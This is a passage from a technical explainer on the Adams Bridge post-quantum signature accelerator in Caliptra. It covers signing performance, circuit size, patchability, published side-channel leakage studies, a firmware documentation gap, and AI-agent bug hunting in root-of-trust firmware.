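Saarinen reports that about 26% of signing rounds succeed, a rate that follows from the algorithm's limits. All 1,792 coefficients of z must pass their check, which happens in about 66% of rounds. The check that protects s2 covers 2,048 coefficients and has a tighter limit, so only about 39% of rounds pass it. The other checks rarely fail, so the overall success rate is about 0.66 × 0.39, or 26%. Signing therefore takes an average of 1/0.26, or 3.85, rounds.

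For the protected design, which includes countermeasures against power analysis, the timing is as follows:

| Operation | Clock cycles | Milliseconds at 600 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Key generation | 15,600 | 0.026 |
| One signing round | 36,700 | 0.061 |
| Signature, mean of 3.85 rounds | 141,300 | 0.235 |
| Signature of 16 rounds | 587,200 | 0.979 |
| Signature of 31 rounds | 1,137,700 | 1.896 |
| Verification | 18,800 | 0.031 |

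CHIPS Alliance calculates an average of 0.245 milliseconds by multiplying the time for one round by four. Saarinen simulated the circuit from its published code and measured a mean of 139,150 cycles, or 0.232 milliseconds. His figures also suggest that preparing the next challenge in advance saved little time in version 1.0, because the fastest signature took 36,640 cycles and the mean implies that each extra round took nearly as many.

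Some signatures take many more rounds than the mean. The chance that 15 rounds in a row fail is 0.74^15, so about 1% of signatures need 16 rounds or more. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut allow 31 rounds for a 99.99% chance of success. The designers followed the advice in FIPS 204 and provided no way to interrupt the loop, so firmware with a deadline has to allow for signatures that take many rounds.

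Even so, ML-DSA-87 usually signs faster than the ECDSA it accompanies. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut put a P-384 ECDSA signature at about 1.8 milliseconds on Caliptra's hardware at 400 MHz, compared with an average of 0.367 milliseconds for ML-DSA-87. Verification is 53 times as fast with ML-DSA-87. By these figures, ML-DSA-87 signing is slower only when it needs 20 or more rounds, which happens for about 3 signatures in 1,000.

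The designers' paper, *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026), reports that the three phases of ML-DSA take 26, 61 and 31 microseconds. These match the specification's times for key generation, one signing round and verification, so a full signature typically takes almost four times as long as the 61 microseconds.

Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues also claim that Adams Bridge improves area-time efficiency for ML-DSA by 27%. This measure is based on a circuit's size multiplied by its running time. Their abstract compares Adams Bridge with "state-of-the-art architectures" without naming them. The comparison would be fair only if the other designs' times also covered a single round.

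### How large the circuit is

The protected version 1.0 occupies 0.114 square millimeters in a 5-nanometer process, and about a fifth of that is memory. Adding ML-KEM did not make the circuit larger, because the designers also simplified some of the protected arithmetic. A later edition of CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* gives 0.1096 square millimeters for both algorithms together. That area is about 3.4 times that of Caliptra's P-384 circuit, but very little of a server processor's several hundred square millimeters.

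Gate counts are harder to reconcile. Kelly gives 1,640,145 gates for the entire Caliptra 2.1 Subsystem, with about 62% of them, or roughly a million, in the cryptographic circuits and key-handling logic. Saarinen estimates 3 million gate equivalents for Adams Bridge 1.0 alone. Adams Bridge is only one part of the subsystem, so Kelly and Saarinen must be counting different things.

Saarinen converted the total area, including the memory, into gates. Without the memory, the figure is about 2.4 million, still far more than Kelly's. The rest of the gap probably comes from how gates are counted. A gate equivalent is the area of one simple gate, so a larger component such as a one-bit storage cell counts as several, while a plain count of gates may include it only once. Kelly calls the number a "logic gate count" but doesn't explain the method. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum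 Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) gives another figure for Adams Bridge, about 1.17 million gate-equivalent cells, which exceeds Kelly's total for all the cryptography in the Subsystem. The areas in square millimeters are safer to compare.

Saarinen also says that other protected ML-DSA circuits are only 10% to 30% as large, but he doesn't name them. He has worked at PQShield, which sells post-quantum hardware, so he knows the field well but isn't disinterested.

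### Fixed and programmable hardware

Saarinen's more serious objection is that nobody can patch Adams Bridge once it is in a chip. If researchers break ML-DSA or find a flaw in how the circuit computes it, the circuit stays as it is for the life of the server.

CHIPS Alliance argues that because the sequencers run instructions, the design leaves room for changes to the ML-DSA standard and for other security levels. But Saarinen found that the instructions are fixed in the hardware code, 324 in one sequencer and 114 in the other. Using instructions makes it easier for the designers to change the next chip, but the instructions can't be changed in chips already sold. Other designs store the program in reloadable memory, according to *WEPWAWET-CORE*.

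Classical cryptography has to stay alongside the new algorithms. If ML-DSA broke, the ROM's compulsory ECDSA check would still stop forged firmware, at least until somebody builds a large quantum computer.

OpenTitan's developers chose a programmable coprocessor, which runs ML-DSA as software from its own memory. lowRISC, which manages the project, explains that attacks on post-quantum hardware and defenses against them are still being researched, so most countermeasures should be in software that developers can improve. The coprocessor in the first OpenTitan chips had too little memory for ML-DSA. The next version has 16 kilobytes for instructions and 32 for data, and lowRISC's *A side channel hardened hardware accelerated implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* describes a protected implementation that fits in this memory. The additions take about 604,000 gate equivalents, 80% of them for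 memory, and roughly double the coprocessor's size.

A protected signing round takes about 1.2 million cycles on OpenTitan, some 33 times as many as on Adams Bridge. This matters less for OpenTitan because it only has to verify signatures during a normal boot, and its developers plan to move signing to a separate reset. Caliptra, however, signs several certificates as it derives its chain of keys. At OpenTitan's speed, four average signatures would take about 18 million cycles, or 46 milliseconds at 400 MHz. That is nearly a quarter of the 200 milliseconds in which version 1.x booted, a noticeable delay but not a prohibitive one. The case for a fixed circuit therefore rests on speed and simplicity, and it seems weaker the more likely ML-DSA or its countermeasures are to need changes.

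Bugs are one reason to expect changes. Bernstein (2026) argues for using elliptic-curve cryptography alongside post-quantum algorithms, mainly because of vulnerabilities in new software. He estimates that even years after the first quantum attack, attackers will be able to break far fewer elliptic-curve keys than ML-DSA keys. His argument concerns implementations, not ML-DSA's mathematics.

The mathematics could also turn out weaker than expected, as happened to another lattice signature in 2026. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a US standard candidate that had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

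The attack on HAWK is not in itself an attack on ML-DSA. HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognizing a simple lattice, or regular grid of points, in disguise, while ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of solving linear equations with small errors and of finding short vectors. A general advance in lattice algorithms would threaten both, but a weakness in HAWK alone is not evidence of one. Even if an attack halved the exponent in Saarinen's estimate for ML-DSA-87, it would still take about 2^126 steps, which is far out of reach. The HAWK attack does undermine the assumption that a few years of expert review are enough to find weaknesses like HAWK's, which makes it riskier to build a young algorithm into silicon without a second signature beside it.

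## How well does it resist attack?

The estimate of 2^252 steps to break ML-DSA-87 assumes that an attacker sees only public keys and signatures. An attacker with physical access to the chip can also measure its power draw, which depends partly on the secret numbers inside it. Leaks of information through power use, emissions or timing are called side channels. Errors in the surrounding firmware can also let an attacker defeat the algorithm without measuring equipment.

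### How power use gives away a key

A stored bit uses much more energy when it flips between 0 and 1 than when it stays the same, so the power a circuit draws in each clock cycle depends slightly on its data. Noise usually hides this effect in a single recording, or trace. But a device signs many times with the same key, and statistics over thousands of traces can reveal it.

ML-DSA is most exposed where it multiplies the secret s1 by the challenge c, because c is public. An attacker who knows c can test guesses about s1 against the chip's measured power consumption. Each transformed coefficient of s1 has about 8.4 million possible values, which a computer can search easily, so the attacker never has to solve the hard equations.

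Masking splits each secret into random shares. To mask a coefficient of 2, the circuit might pick the random number 5,000,000 and store it alongside 3,380,419. The two add up to 2 modulo q, but each share alone is equally likely to be any number. The circuit works on the shares separately and picks new ones each time. Masking with two shares is called first-order masking. It stops an attacker who studies one share at a time. An attacker can still combine measurements of both shares, but this usually takes many more traces.

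Additions and multiplications by public numbers are easy to mask. Comparisons and hashing work on bits, so they need a different kind of share, as well as circuits to convert between the two kinds. Saarinen estimates that ML-DSA needs about a dozen different masked building blocks, whereas RSA and elliptic-curve signatures each have essentially one step to protect.

Shuffling takes fewer resources. The circuit processes the coefficients in a random order, so an attacker doesn't know which coefficient a given moment in the power trace corresponds to. The secret still affects power consumption, but the effect is spread over many positions in the trace.

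### What Adams Bridge protects

According to Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, Adams Bridge masks the coefficient-by-coefficient multiplications and the first of the inverse NTT's eight layers. It then recombines the shares and relies on shuffling for the other seven layers. Each layer starts at one of 64 positions, chosen at random, and continues in a fixed order. Adams Bridge does not mask key generation.

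The designers left the later layers unmasked mainly to keep the hardware small and fast. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut cite earlier protection schemes that multiplied area and delay by as much as 4,569. They also argue that the later layers are much harder to attack. In Iskander and Kirah's summary of the argument, each operation in those layers mixes two 23-bit coefficients, so an attacker has to guess both at once, from 2^46 (about 70 trillion) combinations. The designers concede that the unmasked layers leak but call exploiting the leakage "entirely impractical".

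For key generation, the designers argue that an attacker has no changing public value to compare with the power traces. This argument is reasonable against the standard attack but weaker against an attacker who has practiced on an identical device, which the designers leave out of their analysis. Caliptra also repeats key generation each time it signs, regenerating the same key from its seed.

Even this partial protection takes up most of the circuit. CHIPS Alliance gives these figures for version 1.0 in a 5-nanometer process:

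| | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, mm² | 0.0146 | 0.0921 |
| Memory, mm² | 0.0220 | 0.0220 |
| Total area, mm² | 0.0366 | 0.114 |
| One signing round, cycles | 26,600 | 36,700 |
| Key generation, cycles | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Verification, cycles | 18,800 | 18,800 |

The logic grows more than sixfold, and a signing round takes 38% longer. By comparison, Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut say that protecting Caliptra's P-384 circuit makes it take 1.5 times as long but adds almost no area. For the second version of Adams Bridge, they removed the conversions between the two kinds of share by changing how the masked arithmetic reduces numbers modulo q.

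### The first attack, on an unprotected version

*Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, by Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (January 2025), reported the first published side-channel attack on Adams Bridge. (Merve Karabulut, of Florida Atlantic University, is not the Emre Karabulut who helped design the circuit.) They loaded a version of the design from late October 2024 onto an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip used to test designs, and measured its power use while it signed. They recovered secret coefficients with about 10,000 power traces. Earlier attacks of the same type on another hardware implementation of ML-DSA had needed 66,000 to 70,000.

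The October version had neither masking nor shuffling, and it was not documented as resistant to side-channel attacks. The experiment therefore shows why the circuit needed protection, but doesn't test the protection added later. Caliptra makes the circuit erase its registers after use so that secrets don't linger, but the experiment also showed that the resulting known starting state made the power measurements easier to interpret.

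The abstract says that an attacker can extract Caliptra's secret keys, but the body of the paper describes recovering "partial secret key coefficients". The paper also reports a 99.99% success rate, but in the results that number seems to be the statistical confidence that a guess is correct, not the share of keys recovered. Even so, if the method works on some coefficients, it would probably work on the rest.

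An attacker would need physical access to the chip and signatures on many different messages. Measurements would also be noisier on a server processor than on a test board, because thousands of other circuits draw power at the same time.

### Tests of the protected versions

In May 2025 Saarinen tested version 1.0, which has the countermeasures, by simulating the published hardware code. He counted how many stored bits flipped in each cycle, as a stand-in for power use. He then applied a standard leakage test, which compares runs that use one fixed secret with runs that use a new secret each time. A difference between the two averages counts as leakage if its score is above 4.5 or below -4.5 at any moment.

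With 11,000 simulated traces, the score reached 185. The peak came early in signing, when the circuit unpacks the secret key to transform it, because the key is unmasked at that point. Saarinen also found scores between 54 and 81 in the masked arithmetic and suspected bugs there. A simulation has no electrical noise, so its scores are far higher than a real chip's, but it can identify the exact cycle and wires responsible.

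Saarinen cautioned that leakage alone does not mean an attacker can efficiently recover a key or forge a signature. He thought the circuit's speed might protect it in practice, since it moves many bits at once and an attacker learns little about any one of them. But he objected that nobody can prove a design secure by masking if some of its secrets are unmasked. He recommended masking the whole computation from the start and adding other defenses.

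The designers' own tests used real measurements. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut ran the circuit on an FPGA at 10 MHz and applied the same kind of test to a million traces. Their plots stay within the 4.5 limit for coefficient-by-coefficient multiplication and the inverse NTT. The plots include ML-KEM, so they must come from the second version. In February 2026, Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, reported that tests with up to one million traces confirmed "the elimination of first-order leakage in critical datapaths".

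That is good evidence for the two operations they plotted, since a million traces is a hundred times as many as the 2025 attack needed. But the plots don't cover key unpacking, where Saarinen found the largest signal. A first-order test also checks only one moment at a time, so it can miss an attack that combines information from several moments.

### How much margin does shuffling leave?

Ray Iskander of Verdict Security and Khaled Kirah of Ain Shams University wrote the April and May 2026 papers that question the partial masking, so the papers don't independently confirm each other. Iskander and Kirah analyzed the published hardware code and simulated parts of an attack, but did not measure a device or recover a key.

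Their main point is about how the shuffling adds up. With 64 possible orders in each of seven unmasked layers, there are 64^7, or 2^42, combinations. If an attacker had to search all of them for each of the 2^46 guesses, the total would be 2^88. Iskander and Kirah argue that an attacker can deal with the layers one at a time, so the difficulty doesn't multiply. The 2^88 total is their reconstruction of the designers' argument. They compare it with several alternatives for ML-DSA:

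| Assumptions | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Shuffling multiplies across layers | 2^88 |
| Each layer adds to the work separately, and shuffling is fully effective | About 2^61 |
| Intermediate values for each disputed point | 2^40 to 2^49 |
| Every disputed point favors the attacker | About 2^27 |

I would not put much weight on any single row. The totals range from 2^27, which is feasible on a laptop, to 2^88, which is infeasible. They also multiply guesses by traces, so they don't translate directly into running time.

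The disagreement matters more than the totals, because no published proof supports multiplying the layers together. Starting at a random position is also weaker than a full shuffle, because an attacker who works out where one coefficient falls in the sequence also knows where the rest fall.

Iskander and Kirah also simulated a more advanced attack that uses the known equations between layers to combine many weak clues. Against ML-KEM, it recovered every coefficient under idealized noise corresponding to roughly 1.1 million traces. The attacker must first build a detailed power model, which is easier with an open-source design. For ML-DSA, whose numbers are much larger, the same computation would take about 2^70 steps, which they call infeasible.

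The third version of their paper corrects a long list of errors. Earlier versions reported that the masked part of the inverse NTT passed a simulated leakage test with a score of 3.36, but the test inputs were faulty. With corrected inputs, it fails the test, scoring 5.98 for 1,000 traces and 13.18 for 10,000. However, the test window also includes an unmasked layer, so the result doesn't show that the masking itself fails.

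*Machine-Checked Cardinality Bounds for Masked Barrett Reduction* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) proves that one masked reduction modulo q leaks at most one bit per observation. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) extends this limit to any number of stages, provided that the circuit adds fresh random masks between them. Adams Bridge doesn't add these masks, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Iskander and Kirah stress that this doesn't prove Adams Bridge is insecure, since another argument might still show that it is safe. To meet their conditions, Adams Bridge would have to mask its remaining layers and supply many more random numbers.

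### Where the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from testing different things.

| Study | Version | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karabulut and Azarderakhsh | October 2024, unprotected | Measured on an FPGA | Recovered secret coefficients with about 10,000 traces |
| Saarinen | 1.0, protected | Simulated | Leakage, strongest where the key is unmasked |
| Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues | Second version, protected | Measured on an FPGA | No first-order leakage in critical datapaths, up to a million traces |
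| Iskander and Kirah | Second version, protected | Modeled and simulated | Smaller margin than the designers' argument implies; no key recovered |

The 2025 attack is compatible with the designers' tests because the designers added protection in between. Saarinen's largest signal doesn't contradict the designers' plots either, because it comes from a different operation. The signals he found in the masked arithmetic are harder to reconcile with those plots. The designers may have fixed a problem when they reworked that arithmetic, or noise on the FPGA may have hidden a leak that is visible in a perfect simulation. Testing both versions on the same equipment would help tell these explanations apart.

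A leakage test can't settle the dispute over shuffling, because the designers already accept that the unmasked layers leak. They argue that nobody can use the leakage, and testing that claim means trying to recover a key from the protected circuit. Iskander and Kirah found no published paper that had done so in full by September 2026. That is encouraging, but few outside groups have published work on the circuit.

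### A missing instruction for firmware

When Adams Bridge verifies a signature, it returns a 64-byte value that firmware must compare with part of the signature. It does this instead of returning a single yes-or-no bit because an attacker might flip that bit with a well-timed electrical disturbance. Saarinen found that the hardware documentation left out another check, without which firmware could accept a malformed signature as valid.

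Caliptra's developers added the check to their firmware on 21 March 2025, before Saarinen reported the omission. The security team replied to him on 15 May that the ROM and firmware documentation already included the requirement and that it would add it to the hardware documentation. Saarinen questioned whether the new check would withstand a deliberate electrical disturbance, but he couldn't test this because the firmware was unfinished.

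The omission was probably a greater risk to anyone using Adams Bridge outside Caliptra, who would have to write their own firmware from the documentation. It could also have caused serious problems inside Caliptra if the mistake had reached a chip's ROM.

### AI agents searching for firmware bugs

In November 2026, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues described in *MJOLNIR* a system of AI agents that looks for security bugs in roots of trust. The agents receive a short description of what each project must protect and whom it trusts. Some examine the source files, others try to reject the reported bugs, and another writes a test to reproduce those that aren't rejected. The agents need the descriptions because many bugs in this kind of code never cause a crash, such as when a command works correctly but is available to a caller who shouldn't have it.

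The agents searched code from Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project for server roots of trust. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown and security-relevant:

| Code | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 37 |
| Caliptra MCU ROM and communication code | 9 |
| Caliptra service for deriving other components' identities | 0 |
| OpenTitan firmware and hardware code | 8 |
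| OpenPRoT services | 10 |

The 37 runtime findings include repeats, because they come from nine runs with three AI models, and MacDonald and colleagues counted a bug again if another run found it. The label "security-relevant" is also broad and includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability. Reviewers agreed on whether to apply it only 51% of the time on the 56 runtime findings that more than one of them judged. MacDonald and colleagues settled the disputes by checking the code and each project's security requirements.

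In a separate experiment, MacDonald and colleagues tested the system on Caliptra's 2.1.0 firmware release from March 2026, including its ROM code. They collected 34 security-relevant bugs that developers had fixed between April and October, five of which had public vulnerability numbers. The system found 17 of them with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the best single agents found 12 and 7, respectively. Both runs of the full system missed a bug in how the firmware checked the padding of ML-DSA-87 signatures.

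One of the five numbered bugs, CVE-2026-7328, let callers without the right privileges use certain mailbox commands, which could have allowed them to disrupt the chip or access memory they should not reach. An early prototype of the system found the bug, and developers have since fixed it.

All the Caliptra tests ran on software models, not on chips, and the agents did not examine Caliptra's hardware code. The study therefore provides no evidence about leakage from Adams Bridge. MacDonald and colleagues withheld details of the new findings while developers prepared fixes. Chip makers can update the runtime firmware to fix bugs, but a bug in the MCU's ROM would stay in any chip already made with it.

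The aim is to find bugs before chips reach customers, so the number found is less alarming than it looks. The system now checks proposed changes in the code repositories of three root-of-trust projects, and it checked more than 800 in four months. Still, 34 fixes in about seven months suggest that the 2.1 firmware was far from settled when it was released.

### What certification would test

Validation under the FIPS 140-3 standard mainly tests whether a cryptographic module gives the right answers and meets a list of design requirements. Saarinen said in May 2025 that leakage tests were only slowly being added for the higher security levels. A certificate at a lower level would therefore provide little evidence about whether an attacker could extract a key by measuring power.

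Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, goes further at its higher levels, where a laboratory tries to break the product and scores the attack by the time, skill and equipment it takes. Saarinen notes that buyers commonly require this testing for roots of trust. However, Germany's security agency had received no requests to certify a post-quantum product under the scheme by January 2025, and its French counterpart was still working out how to test ML-DSA.

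Power leakage also depends on how a manufacturer lays out the circuit and supplies it with power. Two companies could use the same Adams Bridge code and produce chips that leak differently, so each would need to test its own chip.
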